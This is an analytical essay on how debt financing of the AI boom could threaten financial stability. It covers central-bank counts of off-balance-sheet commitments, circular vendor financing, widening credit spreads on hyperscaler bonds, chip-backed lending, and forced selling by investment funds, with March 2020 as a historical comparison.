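The ECB's figure of more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments is for the second quarter of 2026. It comes from *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, a study in the Review by Puga (2026) and five other ECB economists, who used the filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. They called the promised payments "debt-like in economic terms" and found that the total was well above the liabilities on the companies' balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg.

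The Fed counted more than $3 trillion at the same companies, excluding Anthropic. Its total consists of more than $1 trillion of leases that have not begun and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees of the future value of assets such as chips. Both central banks' figures run to the second quarter.

Anthropic may account for part of the gap, since a fast-growing AI developer has to reserve large amounts of computing capacity years in advance. Lichtenberg notes that the methods also differ, and both central banks gave a lower limit ("more than") instead of an exact total, so the actual difference might not be close to $1 trillion.

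Adding up commitments across companies that buy from each other can also count the same computing capacity more than once. Suppose Anthropic promises a cloud company $10 billion for computing over several years, and the cloud company promises a chipmaker $6 billion for the chips it will need. The commitments add up to $16 billion, but only Anthropic's $10 billion is due to come from outside the chain of suppliers. A total that includes an AI developer is therefore harder to interpret, although each promise binds the company that made it.

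The commitments also overlap with the $5.5 trillion investment forecast. A contract to buy chips in 2028 can be part of both, so adding the two figures would count some spending twice.

Neither total is an estimate of losses. Lichtenberg reports that Michael Barr, a Fed governor, described the Fed's figure as the "potential maximum nominal value" of the obligations. That figure is undiscounted, so the lease in the earlier example would count as $150 billion rather than $97 billion. It also includes guarantees that may never cost anything. If a firm guarantees that chips will be worth at least $10 billion, and there is a one in five chance that they will be worth only $6 billion, its expected loss is $0.8 billion (a fifth of $4 billion). Even when a firm has to pay a lease or purchase contract in full, it gets computing capacity in return, so it loses only the amount by which that capacity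 is worth less than the price.

In a stress test for Chicago Booth, Hepp estimated that lenders would permanently lose about $60 billion to $140 billion in a severe fall that wiped $10 trillion to $14 trillion off the value of AI-linked shares. Those losses to lenders are a small fraction of the commitments in either central bank's count. Hepp did not forecast such a fall, and his debt totals exclude leases that have been signed but have not started. His estimate also depends on assumptions about how each type of loan would perform, for which there is little history.

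The totals are more useful for measuring how much of their future income the firms have already promised. Barr expected the seven firms' recorded debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year. The Fed warns that the commitments are not directly comparable with debt, but if discounting reduced the $3 trillion by a third, the remaining $2 trillion would still be more than twice the recorded debt. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports from Barr's speech that the commitments have also grown faster than the debt. An investor who followed only the recorded debt would therefore have underestimated both how much the firms owed and how quickly that amount was growing.

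### How circular financing hides demand

Some AI suppliers, mainly chipmakers and cloud companies, fund their own customers, the AI developers. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a developer that has another $5 billion from its own customers. If the developer spends all $15 billion on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $15 billion of sales but has taken in only $5 billion of cash, net of its investment and before the cost of making the chips. Its stake in the developer may turn out to be worth more or less than $10 billion.

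If half of each sale is profit, the chipmaker reports a profit of $7.5 billion, including $5 billion from sales that it financed. If investors pay thirty times earnings and expect the financed sales to continue, the $10 billion investment would add $150 billion to the chipmaker's market value.

It is unclear how much the developer would have spent on chips without the chipmaker's $10 billion. It could have bought only $5 billion of chips if nobody else had invested, but would still have bought $15 billion if another investor had put in the same amount. Reported sales are the same in both cases, and outsiders can't learn from any company's accounts what other investors would have done.

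The ECB study takes a firmer view, stating that such deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider", according to Lichtenberg. If AI disappointed, the chipmaker would sell fewer chips to the developer, and its stake in the developer would lose value.

Suppliers can support demand for their products without buying a stake in their customers. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy, through early 2032, any data-centre capacity that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, could not sell. Chicago Booth gives this as an example of a supplier supporting the value of its own hardware. CoreWeave can show its lenders that it has a buyer of last resort, which makes it easier to borrow money to buy Nvidia's chips.

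The same links affect reported profits. According to the ECB study, "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon includes gains from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic. If a company owns 10 per cent of a developer whose value rises from $300 billion to $500 billion, it can report a $20 billion gain without receiving any cash. Part of the strong earnings that seem to justify AI share prices may therefore come from rising valuations of other AI firms, and these gains would reverse if those valuations fell. Investors can exclude such gains because the companies report them separately, but it is much harder to exclude sales to customers that the seller has financed.

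### How far ordinary practice and large profits answer the concern

Vendor finance, in which a seller helps its customers pay for its products, is old and common. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and makers of heavy machinery lease it to builders. A supplier often understands its customers and the resale value of its products better than a bank does, so it can sensibly lend when a bank would hesitate to. It may also earn a good return by investing in a promising customer.

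Unlike a carmaker, which lends to many drivers whose incomes come from different jobs, the AI suppliers have a few very large customers that all depend on demand for AI. One driver's default does little to the price of used cars, but if several developers defaulted together, their chips would reach the second-hand market at the same time and push down the price just when the makers' guarantees fell due. *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026), an account of the Fed's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays a similar concern that guarantees and stakes together may leave large firms much more exposed to a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest.

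The largest firms' profits are a stronger reason for reassurance. Hepp writes in his Chicago Booth article that the hyperscalers are not in financial difficulty and that their conventional leverage is manageable. Aldasoro and colleagues found that these firms entered the boom with less debt than other American companies, and judged in January that the risks to financial stability appeared moderate. If the $4 trillion fell due evenly over ten years, it would cost the eight firms $400 billion a year. The five hyperscalers alone are spending nearly twice that on investment this year, and they could cut new projects to meet existing commitments.

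Those profits protect lenders to Microsoft or Alphabet far better than lenders to a company whose only business is AI. Specialist computing firms have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets, by Hepp's estimate, and AI developers have signed leases that they can honour only if their revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding them. A hyperscaler's profits do not always protect its landlord's lenders either, because even a financially healthy tenant can decline to renew the lease on a data centre it no longer needs. The owner would then have to repay its debt without the rent.

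## How the fall could reach corporate credit

A fall in a company's share price can cost its lenders money, even though a rise earns them nothing beyond their loan and the agreed interest. When the company's assets lose value, shareholders bear the loss first, so their stake, the equity, is a cushion that protects lenders.

### Why lenders watch the share price

For example, two firms might each have assets of 1,000. The first owes 100 and has equity of 900, and the second owes 600 and has equity of 400. If the assets of both fall by 30 per cent, each firm has 700 left. Debt is then 14 per cent of assets at the first firm and 86 per cent at the second, whose equity has shrunk to 100.

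Neither firm has missed a payment, but lending to the high-debt firm has become much riskier. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that its assets will halve over the next year. Before the fall, that would have left assets of 500 to cover debts of 600, a shortfall of 100. Now it would leave only 350, a shortfall of 250. The lenders' expected loss rises from 1.7 to 4.2 per cent of the debt, so anyone making a new one-year loan would want roughly 2.5 percentage points more in interest. Lenders to the low-debt firm would get all their money back even if its assets halved now.

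Much of an AI firm's value lies in profits it has yet to earn. Lenders cannot inspect those profits, but the share price is the market's running estimate of them. If the price falls because investors expect less revenue, the firm will probably have less cash to repay its debts. But if it falls only because investors want a higher return for holding risky shares, the firm may still earn as much cash as forecast.

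Even then, the firm can raise less money by selling shares. In early November Meta was planning to raise up to $60 billion by gradually selling new shares at the market price, according to *美元市场融资成本上升，金融风险成为关注焦点，美科技巨头密集涌向欧洲发债* (昭, 李 and 陈, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. If Meta's share price fell by 36 per cent before the sales began, the same number of shares would raise about $38 billion. Meta would then have to borrow the other $22 billion, sell more shares or build less.

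The strongest AI firms have very large equity. Nvidia and Alphabet were together worth more than $9 trillion in August. After a 36 per cent fall they would still be worth about $5.8 trillion, seven times the $800 billion of recorded debt that Barr expects at seven big technology companies by the end of the year. That debt figure excludes off-balance-sheet commitments, and one firm's equity does not protect another firm's lenders. Still, a company like Alphabet is unlikely to default, and its lenders are more likely to lose money through a fall in the price of its bonds.

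### How a wider spread becomes a loss

The loss from a wider credit spread depends on the bond's duration, which is the average wait for its payments, weighted by their present value. A ten-year bond that pays 4 per cent a year has a duration of a little over eight years, because some of the money arrives earlier as interest.

Duration gives a quick estimate of how much a bond's price will change:

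percentage fall in price ≈ duration × rise in yield in percentage points

If a bond has a duration of eight years and its spread rises by 100 basis points, it loses about 8 per cent of its value. A bond worth €1,000 drops to about €920, although the company still makes every payment. This estimate multiplies the duration by the rise in the spread. The strict formula first divides the duration by one plus the yield, which makes a small difference.

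Longer bonds lose more value when spreads rise. 昭 and colleagues report that Meta sold 30-year dollar bonds on 3 November at a yield of 7.36 per cent. Such a bond has a duration of about 12 years, so a rise of 100 basis points in its spread would lower its price by about 11 per cent. Multiplying the duration by the rise in the spread gives 12 per cent, because this method slightly overstates the effect of large increases.

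These estimates assume that yields on safe government bonds stay the same. In many downturns those yields fall, because central banks cut interest rates and investors buy safer assets. If the spread rose by 100 basis points while safe yields fell by 50, the bond with a duration of eight years would lose only about 4 per cent. Safe yields are less likely to fall when inflation is rising and central banks are raising rates, as they are now.

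An investor who holds the bond to maturity recovers the loss if the company repays in full. But a fund that values its holdings every day records the loss immediately, and anyone who has to sell the bond before it matures makes the loss permanent.

### Why hyperscalers pay more than their ratings suggest

Spreads on hyperscalers' bonds have already widened relative to those on bonds from other companies with the same credit rating, especially at long maturities. Colliander, citing the Review, reports that the ECB thinks this may mean investors consider the rating agencies too generous.

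Meta's 30-year bond yielded 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt of the same maturity. In the same week, Alphabet sold a 19-year euro bond at 5.29 per cent, 1.7 percentage points above German government debt. 昭 and colleagues write that Alphabet had paid far less when it last borrowed in euros, in May, and that the yield premium on big technology companies' bonds over other investment-grade debt is at its highest since 2003.

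Meta's spread is too wide to reflect only expected losses from default. If lenders expected to recover 40 per cent of their money after a default, a spread of 2.2 percentage points would be justified by a default risk of about 3.7 per cent a year, or nearly one in three over ten years. That is implausible for a company with Meta's profits. Lenders must also be charging for other things, such as the risk of a lower rating or the difficulty of finding buyers for so many new bonds.

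Marianne Palmu, an economist at the Finnish research firm Inderes, attributes the wider spreads to heavier borrowing and uncertainty about long-term earnings. If borrowing is the main cause, the ratings may be right, and spreads could narrow once the firms borrow less. Doubts about earnings would be more serious because they would grow in an AI downturn.

Rating agencies, like investors, have difficulty judging those earnings. Nangle (2026) reports in a Financial Times article, *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*, that S&P Global Ratings complained that the six largest hyperscalers "don't quantify their returns on investment on AI". S&P therefore assumes that the investments will work out. It also limits each company's debt-like commitments relative to its earnings, and may lower the company's rating if they exceed that limit.

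The ratings, like the share prices, therefore depend partly on expected AI revenue. If that revenue fell short, the firms' earnings would be lower relative to their commitments, and some firms could exceed S&P's limits without borrowing more. For example, a firm with commitments of $300 billion and annual earnings of $150 billion has a ratio of two. If earnings fell to $100 billion, the ratio would rise to three.

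The agencies may also be missing some of the debt. S&P official Mark Habib said in October that the largest hyperscalers might have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). Later that month, S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's rating because of growing strain on the company's balance sheet. A lower outlook means a downgrade may follow, but it doesn't change the rating itself.

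In its study of AI debt, the ECB compares these doubts with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when high ratings hid the risk in American mortgage debt. Lichtenberg notes that the ECB is more measured about ratings than the official American inquiry was about the rating agencies' role in that crisis. The comparison is also weaker for hyperscalers than for their suppliers and landlords. Alphabet and Microsoft can repay their bonds from businesses that already make large profits, whereas many of the mortgages behind the failed securities went to people who could not afford them.

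### When loans outlast the chips behind them

Specialist computing firms and data-centre owners have much less equity and depend on a few customers. Some borrow against their chips, which the lender can seize and sell if the borrower stops paying. This protects the lender only if the chips keep their value throughout the loan.

As a hypothetical example, a computing firm buys chips for $1 billion and borrows $800 million of the cost, to be repaid in equal amounts over eight years. If the chips lose 40 per cent of their remaining value each year, they are worth $360 million after two years, when the firm still owes $600 million. A lender who seized the chips at that point would lose $240 million, or 40 per cent of the outstanding debt. If the firm had to repay over four years instead, it would owe only $400 million by then, and the lender would lose $40 million.

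The lender gets its money back as long as customers keep renting the chips and the firm keeps paying. It loses money only if the firm defaults and the chips are worth less than the debt. If each had a 10 per cent chance and they were unrelated, the chance of both would be 1 per cent. If the lender lost 40 per cent of the outstanding loan when both happened, its expected loss would be 0.4 per cent. But a slump in demand for AI would cause both. If they always happened together, the chance of both would be 10 per cent and the expected loss would be 4 per cent. A lender that treated the two risks as unrelated would therefore charge far too little interest.

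A borrower can also get into trouble when it has to refinance, even if its customers are still paying. For example, a data-centre owner might have a $1 billion loan at 6.5 per cent that falls due in one payment. It collects $90 million a year in rent after running costs, which covers the $65 million of interest. If nervous lenders wanted 9.5 per cent on a new loan, the interest would be $95 million, more than the owner collects. The owner would have to put in more of its own money or sell the data centre, probably at a low price.

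When investors demand a wider spread on a hyperscaler's bonds, lenders have reason to demand at least as large an increase on a data-centre loan that depends on rent from that company. Doubts about Meta or Oracle can therefore raise borrowing costs for a small developer, even if its building is on schedule.

Diversification protects most private credit funds from the worst of this. At the time of the BIS's January paper, AI loans were about 5 per cent of the average fund's lending. A 40 per cent loss on all of them would cost the fund 2 per cent of its loans, or 4 per cent of its investors' money if the fund had borrowed as much as its investors put in. A fund that lent only to data centres and chip owners could lose most of its investors' money. The same loss rate on the roughly $200 billion of private credit lent to AI companies would come to $80 billion. That is a harsh assumption, given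 that Hepp's stress test for Chicago Booth put the losses of all AI lenders at $60 billion to $140 billion.

Private credit losses can also take a long time to show. These loans have no daily market price, so the fund's manager estimates their value. The manager may also give a struggling borrower more time or add unpaid interest to the debt. This can rescue a sound business, but it can delay recognizing a loss. Steady valuations at private credit funds in the first months of a downturn would therefore be poor evidence that their loans were safe.

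### What US technology firms owe in euros

European investors can lend to the hyperscalers in euros. In August the hyperscalers had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding, according to Palmu's summary of *Big tech, big debt* (2026), a post on the ECB's blog. That was around 1 per cent of the main euro corporate bond indices, but the companies accounted for nearly 10 per cent of new issues. Amazon and Alphabet led the borrowing, the Italian journalist Federica Meta reported in *AI, le Big Tech Usa aumentano le emissioni di bond in euro* (2026).

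The two percentages differ because one covers all outstanding bonds and the other only new ones. If hyperscalers continued to issue a tenth of new bonds, with maturities similar to those of other issuers, their share of the indices would gradually rise towards a tenth as older bonds matured. Funds that track these indices would have to buy more of the hyperscalers' debt, because bond indices usually weight companies by how much they owe.

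The August total is already out of date. Alphabet announced a €6 billion sale on 2 November, according to Marketplace's *Why Alphabet and other big tech firms are raising money in euros* (2026). Two days later Meta issued its first euro bonds, which 昭 and colleagues put at €8.25 billion, with maturities of up to 38 years. If nothing else had changed since August, the two sales would have raised the total by more than a third, to about €54 billion.

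Zhang Zhipeng, who runs an AI programme at Shanghai International Studies University, told Global Times that companies borrow in euros to pay lower interest rates than in dollars and to avoid depending on one increasingly expensive market. A company with earnings in Europe can also use them to repay the debt without worrying about the exchange rate.

*Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026), in the November Review, examines what the borrowing means for investors. The effect is greatest at long maturities. Colliander reports that hyperscalers now account for nearly 8 per cent of euro investment-grade bonds with more than ten years left, compared with 1 per cent of the whole market in August. These long-dated bonds also lose the most value when spreads widen. If the hyperscalers' bonds fell by 11 per cent, an investor who held long euro corporate bonds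 in proportion to the market would lose nearly 1 per cent of the portfolio.

Such bonds suit insurers and pension funds, which have promised payments decades ahead. Colliander reports that euro area investment funds have started to buy AI firms' debt too. The €54 billion does not measure euro area investors' holdings, because investors elsewhere can buy euro bonds and euro area investors can buy dollar bonds. Lagarde (2026) wrote in her November letter that euro area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly and that their exposure to AI debt was low.

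An 8 per cent loss on all €54 billion of the hyperscalers' euro bonds would be about €4.3 billion, compared with the €158 billion households would lose in the earlier example of a fall in technology shares. Losses on these bonds alone would therefore be too small to threaten the euro area's financial system. The ECB's warning about corporate credit depends much more on whether spreads would also widen for other companies.

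### How spreads could widen for companies outside AI

Heavy borrowing by AI firms could raise other companies' borrowing costs even before an AI downturn begins. If Alphabet offers investors more than 5 per cent, a European telecoms company with a lower credit rating will find it harder to sell bonds that pay the same. Zhang argues that the generous terms on American technology bonds raise the standard by which investors judge European bonds. According to 昭 and colleagues, Ted Pick, chief executive of the bank Morgan Stanley, warned that good companies outside AI could be crowded out.

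Palmu reports that demand for European companies' bonds has remained stable so far, although some companies have timed their sales to avoid competing with a hyperscaler. Lagarde wrote that the ECB had found "only small and temporary effects" on when similar companies issued bonds and what they paid. She thought other companies might benefit, because the hyperscalers attract new investors to the euro bond market. The hyperscalers' long-dated, highly rated bonds add variety to a market in which, Palmu notes, banks and borrowers with middling ratings have traditionally been prominent.

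The unusually high premium on technology bonds also suggests that investors are treating AI as a separate risk. If they had become equally worried about every company, other spreads would have risen too and the premium would not have grown. But the ECB's evidence comes from a period when AI firms were borrowing heavily and still growing. In a slump they would probably sell fewer bonds, making it easier for other companies to find lenders. The danger would then come from fear, a weaker economy and sales by funds that needed cash.

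The ECB study *Unwinding of corporate spread compression* examines what would follow if narrow corporate spreads widened again. Spreads are compressed when investors accept little extra yield for lending to companies instead of governments, or to weak companies instead of strong ones.

Narrow spreads leave bondholders with little extra income to offset a fall in price. A bond with a spread of 80 basis points pays 0.8 per cent a year more than a safe government bond. If its duration is eight years, a rise of 10 basis points in the spread lowers its price by about 0.8 per cent, which cancels the year's extra income. If the spread were 200 basis points, it would take a rise of 25 basis points to cancel the extra income. Holders of bonds with narrow spreads therefore have more reason to sell quickly when they think spreads are about to rise.

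Wider spreads affect companies more slowly than their bondholders. A manufacturer with €1 billion of fixed-rate debt, a fifth of which matures each year, has to replace only €200 million in the first year. If its spread has widened by one percentage point, it pays €2 million more in annual interest on the new debt. The extra cost reaches €10 million a year only after it has replaced all its bonds, and spreads may have narrowed again by then. A weak company that has to refinance everything at once pays the wider spread on all its debt immediately. According to one of the Review's section headings, AI-related exposures "add to corporate risks" among firms that are already sensitive to interest rates, energy costs and trade.

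Far more money is at stake than in AI debt alone. If €40 billion was about 1 per cent of the euro corporate bond indices, those indices cover around €4 trillion of bonds. Assuming an average duration of five years, a rise of 50 basis points in all spreads would cost holders about €100 billion. That is more than twenty times the loss on the hyperscalers' euro bonds in the earlier example, even though spreads rose twice as far there. Of the risks in the warning, a general rise in spreads could do the most damage, but it also has the least direct evidence behind it, because investors have so far demanded much higher spreads from AI firms but not from other companies.

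### What has changed since the BIS called the risks moderate

In a January BIS paper, Aldasoro and colleagues judged that the AI boom's risks to the economy and financial stability "appear moderate", provided that AI firms met high earnings expectations. They also saw a sign of tension in share prices, which had come to reflect far more optimism than debt prices did. Some difference is normal, because only shareholders gain from a spectacular success. But if the profits were nearly certain, one would expect debt prices to reflect more of that optimism.

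Since then the firms have borrowed much more. Lenders now charge more, and the cost of insuring against a default by many of the big technology companies is close to a record high, according to 昭 and colleagues. The two central banks' counts of off-balance-sheet commitments, published in November, also show more clearly how much the firms have promised to pay.

Higher borrowing costs compensate lenders better for risk and may discourage the least promising projects. The hyperscalers still have high credit ratings and large profits, and euro area investors still own little of their debt. The BIS's judgement therefore remains reasonable for direct losses on the strongest firms' bonds. It is less reassuring about data-centre owners and borrowers that use chips as collateral, and it came before much of this year's lending.

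The debt could also become riskier as it grows. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of bonds next year, as 昭 and colleagues report, and Lagarde expects a broader range of AI firms to join them. Many of these firms will probably have lower ratings and less equity than Alphabet, so the same fall in AI revenue would cause larger losses for their lenders.

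## How investment funds could pass losses on

A fund that needs cash may sell the bonds of companies that have nothing to do with AI. Most funds for ordinary savers are open-ended, meaning they issue new units when savers put money in and cancel units when savers take it out. The price of a unit is the value of the fund's assets divided by the number of units. Many funds calculate this price every day and pay savers within a few days of a request to withdraw money.

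A fund can usually sell Microsoft shares quickly. Corporate bonds can take longer to sell because one company may have dozens of different bonds outstanding, and some do not trade for days. A fund that owns such bonds and offers daily redemption has a liquidity mismatch: it has promised to repay investors faster than it can sell its assets at normal prices. This usually causes little trouble because money from new investors covers many of the withdrawals.

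### Why savers who leave early can gain

Suppose a fund has 1,000 units and owns corporate bonds with a quoted value of €100,000, so each unit is worth €100. Savers redeem 200 units and receive €20,000. The fund has no spare cash, and buyers will pay only 95 per cent of the quoted price for a quick sale, so it has to sell bonds with a quoted value of about €21,053. The remaining 800 units share €78,947 of bonds. If quoted prices stay the same, each unit is now worth €98.68, so the savers who stayed have lost 1.3 per cent even though nothing has happened to the companies that issued the bonds.

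If half the savers had left, the others would have lost 5.3 per cent. The general formula, where *r* is the fraction of units redeemed and *d* is the discount on a quick sale, is:

loss to those who stay = (*r* × *d*) ÷ ((1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*))

The loss rises faster than the number of people redeeming. A saver who expects many others to redeem therefore has a reason to go first, even if the bonds seem safe. Economists call this a first-mover advantage.

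Outdated prices have the same effect. If the bonds are worth €95,000 but the fund still uses the old quotes, the early leavers receive €100 for units worth €95. Even if the fund can sell its bonds at their true value, the remaining units are worth only €93.75 once the quotes are updated.

A bank run works in a similar way, but the incentive to run is stronger because a bank owes depositors a fixed sum, so the last in the queue may get nothing. A fund owes savers only what their units are worth, and those who stay still own their share of the remaining assets.

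ETFs weaken the incentive further. Savers leave an ETF by selling their units to other investors on the stock exchange, so the fund does not have to sell anything. If sellers outnumber buyers, the units may trade below the value of the fund's assets, and the savers who leave bear that cost. Specialised trading firms can then buy the cheap units and exchange them with the fund for a basket of its securities. Those firms may sell the securities, so ETFs protect the market less than they protect the savers who stay.

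### How redemptions, debt and margin calls lead to sales

A fund that invests in several markets can spread losses from one market to another when it meets redemptions. The fund in this example has no debt and starts with assets of 100.

| Asset | At the start | After shares fall by 30 per cent | After savers redeem 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Government bonds | 25 | 25 | 21.2 |
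| Corporate bonds | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Shares | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 88 | 79.2 |

Savers withdraw 10 per cent of the remaining 88, or 8.8. The manager pays out all 5 of the fund's cash and sells 3.8 of government bonds, whose price had not fallen. Government bonds cost the least to sell quickly, and selling shares would mean accepting the new low price.

The manager could instead have sold a tenth of every asset, which would have kept the mix unchanged and been fairer to the savers who stayed. Selling the assets that are easiest to sell first avoids a discount today, but leaves those savers with a fund that has no cash and fewer government bonds. After two more withdrawals of 10 per cent, the fund would have about 6.2 of government bonds left, not quite enough to meet a fourth, so it would then have to sell corporate bonds or shares.

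Some mixed funds also have a target for each type of asset. If this fund aimed to keep 40 per cent in shares, it would have to buy 3.7 of shares after the redemptions and sell the same amount of bonds to pay for them. Such funds help to steady share prices during a fall, but they add to selling in the bond market.

A fund that has borrowed may have to sell even if no savers leave. Suppose a second fund has assets of 300, financed with 100 of investors' capital and 200 of debt. A 5 per cent loss reduces its assets to 285 and its capital to 85, so its leverage rises from 3 to about 3.4. To return to 3, it can hold only 255 of assets, so it has to sell 30 and use the money to repay debt. The general rule is:

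required sale = (original leverage − 1) × loss

With leverage of 3, the fund has to sell twice as much as it lost, and with leverage of 10, nine times as much. This is why the ECB worries about hedge funds that use borrowed money to hold large positions in government bonds. European Union rules allow ordinary retail funds to borrow only temporarily and only up to 10 per cent of their assets, but these funds can also take on leverage through derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

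Derivatives can also lead to margin calls, which are demands for more collateral, the cash or securities that a fund hands over to back its obligations. For example, a fund might put down a 10 per cent deposit on futures contracts that gain and lose value like €100 million of shares. If share prices fall by 4 per cent, the fund owes €4 million, usually by the next day. The clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, may also raise the deposit to 15 per cent because prices have become more volatile. The contracts now cover €96 million of shares, so the deposit would rise from €10 million to €14.4 million. The fund would have to find €8.4 million in all.

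A fund can face a margin call without having lost money overall. Many European funds that own American shares use currency contracts to protect against a fall in the dollar. If the dollar rises, the shares are worth more in euros and the contract loses about as much. The fund has to cover the loss on the contract in cash, but it gets no cash from the gain on the shares unless it sells them.

What can stop a fund from selling assets depends on why it is selling. A fund can limit withdrawals to slow redemptions, but that does not help it make a payment due to a clearing house the next day.

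### What euro area funds own and how much cash they hold

The first fund lost 12 per cent because all its shares fell by 30 per cent. A fall confined to AI would cause a much smaller loss. Euro area non-banks have 16 to 26 per cent of their shareholdings in American technology and AI firms. If only those firms' shares fell, by 36 per cent, non-banks would lose 6 to 9 per cent of the value of all their shares. With share losses on that scale, the first fund would lose 2 to 4 per cent. Large redemptions are therefore much more likely if the fall spreads to the rest of the stock market.

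The amount at risk also depends on which companies count as AI firms. The €440 billion that Andersson and colleagues attribute to euro area households covers only the Magnificent Seven, which include Apple and Tesla, though both earn most of their money outside AI, and exclude Broadcom and Oracle, which have large AI commitments. The figure also excludes more than a year of price changes, and it is an estimate for households rather than a total for funds. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the economists matched funds' holdings with data on who had invested in the funds.

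A count of AI funding would also have to include bonds and loans, because a count based on shares would miss a fund that holds no Nvidia shares but has lent to the owner of a data centre. Zander (2026) examines this broader funding in *Funding the AI revolution*, a post on the ECB's blog on 6 October, using evidence from different sectors of the euro area.

The ECB has worried about funds' low cash holdings for at least two years. Reuters' *ECB warns of 'bubble' in AI stocks as funds deplete cash buffers* (2024) reported this concern alongside the one about AI shares, which were much more expensive by the summer of 2026. Low cash matters only once something else makes savers withdraw their money, so it is little help in predicting when a fall will happen.

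Funds have a good reason to keep little cash. If the rest of a fund's assets earn 6 per cent a year and cash earns 2 per cent, holding 5 per cent in cash reduces savers' returns by 0.2 percentage points a year, more than many index funds charge in fees. The ECB measures the buffer as cash divided by total assets, which can make a fund look less prepared than it is. The first fund had only 5 per cent in cash but another 25 per cent in government bonds, which it could normally sell within a day.

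In its May 2026 Review, the ECB said that unexpected redemptions and margin calls could challenge open-ended corporate bond funds more than other non-banks, because these funds have low liquidity buffers. The Cyprus Mail article *Technology sector valuations raise concerns for euro area investors* (2026) describes a similar weakness, in which limited cash and "pockets of leverage" could turn withdrawals into forced sales.

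The word "pockets" means that leverage is high at some funds and low at many others. The ECB warned in November that leverage and redemption pressures at investment funds were rising. But EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) reports that the ECB's call for action on cash shortages and heavy borrowing concerned only some non-banks. High average leverage would be more worrying than a few heavily indebted funds, unless those few were very large or all owned the same assets.

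Funds faced a mild test in early 2026. After war broke out in the Middle East, investors moved money into funds that hold inflation-protected debt. In slides accompanying the May Review, the ECB said that non-banks had remained resilient so far, but that more volatility could lead to margin calls and "additional outflows from riskier funds". So some savers had already left the riskier funds, and those funds had coped. This shock differed from an AI slump, though, because it began with energy prices and gave investors a reason to switch between types of bonds.

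It is less clear why an AI slump would make savers leave corporate bond funds. A fund that tracks American shares holds no corporate bonds and can meet redemptions by selling its shares, which are among the easiest assets to sell. Losses on AI shares can spread to corporate bonds through a mixed fund, such as the one in the first example, or through frightened savers who also withdraw from their bond funds. The ECB's warning about forced sales of corporate bonds depends on how common such funds and savers are.

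Sales by euro area funds would probably have little effect on AI shares themselves. If the households' €440 billion lost 36 per cent and they redeemed a tenth of the rest, funds would have to raise about €28 billion, while Nvidia, Alphabet and Apple alone were worth more than $13 trillion in August. That €28 billion is also only about 0.7 per cent of the bonds in the main euro corporate indices, but many of those bonds trade rarely, so sales within a few days could lower their prices noticeably.

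According to an ECB blog post republished by the business group EACCNY, euro area non-banks, including investment funds, have moved their portfolios towards foreign assets, particularly American shares, which has contributed to a weak recovery in European companies' external financing. If funds then sold European bonds to cover withdrawals, they would be selling the debt of companies that had benefited little from the AI boom.

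### What funds sold in March 2020

The best historical test of forced selling is March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic shut down much of the world economy. American and euro area share prices fell by more than a third in about a month. Investors withdrew around 5 per cent of the money in American bond funds in March. Withdrawals from corporate bond funds were heaviest where the bonds were hardest to sell, which is consistent with the first-mover argument.

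Many bond funds, like the fund in the example, sold government bonds first. These usually gain value when shares fall, and did so early in the crisis. But between 9 and 18 March, while shares were still falling, the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 0.5 per cent to almost 1.2 per cent, which lowered their price by about 6 per cent. Others were selling too. Foreign central banks needed dollars, clearing houses demanded larger deposits, and leveraged hedge funds cut their positions. The banks that normally buy bonds from clients and resell them had limited room to take on more.

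The average credit spread on investment-grade American corporate bonds rose from about 1 percentage point in February to about 4 in late March. Sales by funds caused only part of this rise. Lockdowns had cut off the income of airlines, hotels and many other companies, so lenders would have asked for wider spreads even if no fund had sold a bond.

The recovery is better evidence that a shortage of cash had pushed prices down. On 23 March the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds for the first time. Spreads soon began to narrow, even though the pandemic was still getting worse and the Federal Reserve bought nothing under this programme for seven weeks, and only about $14 billion in total. Investors seem to have become willing to hold the bonds once they knew there would be a buyer if they needed one. But the promise also made it easier for companies to refinance their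 debts, so some of the narrowing reflected a lower risk of default.

Central banks intervened far more heavily in the government bond market. The Fed cut interest rates almost to zero and bought more than $1 trillion of US government bonds in about a month. On 18 March 2020 the ECB announced a €750 billion programme to buy government and corporate debt. Because central banks acted so early, nobody knows how much more the funds would have sold or how far prices would have fallen without their intervention.

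An AI slump would probably do less harm to corporate bond funds at first than the pandemic did. The pandemic threatened almost every borrower, whereas a supermarket or a water company would earn much the same income if AI revenue disappointed. Savers would therefore have less reason to withdraw money from funds that lend to such companies.

However, central banks might be slower to help than they were in 2020, when inflation was low, because buying bonds on a large scale now would work against their rate increases. They could still buy bonds briefly to calm a market, as the Bank of England did for two weeks in the autumn of 2022, when British inflation was around 10 per cent.

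### Whether savers would stay and others would buy

Most savers leave their money in place during a crisis. Even in March 2020, about 95 per cent of the money in American bond funds stayed there. Many people save for retirement through automatic monthly payments and seldom look at the balance, and some would lose a tax benefit if they withdrew. However, a withdrawal of 5 per cent would have used up all the cash held by the fund in the first example. Some funds also lost much more than the average, and these held the bonds that were hardest to sell.

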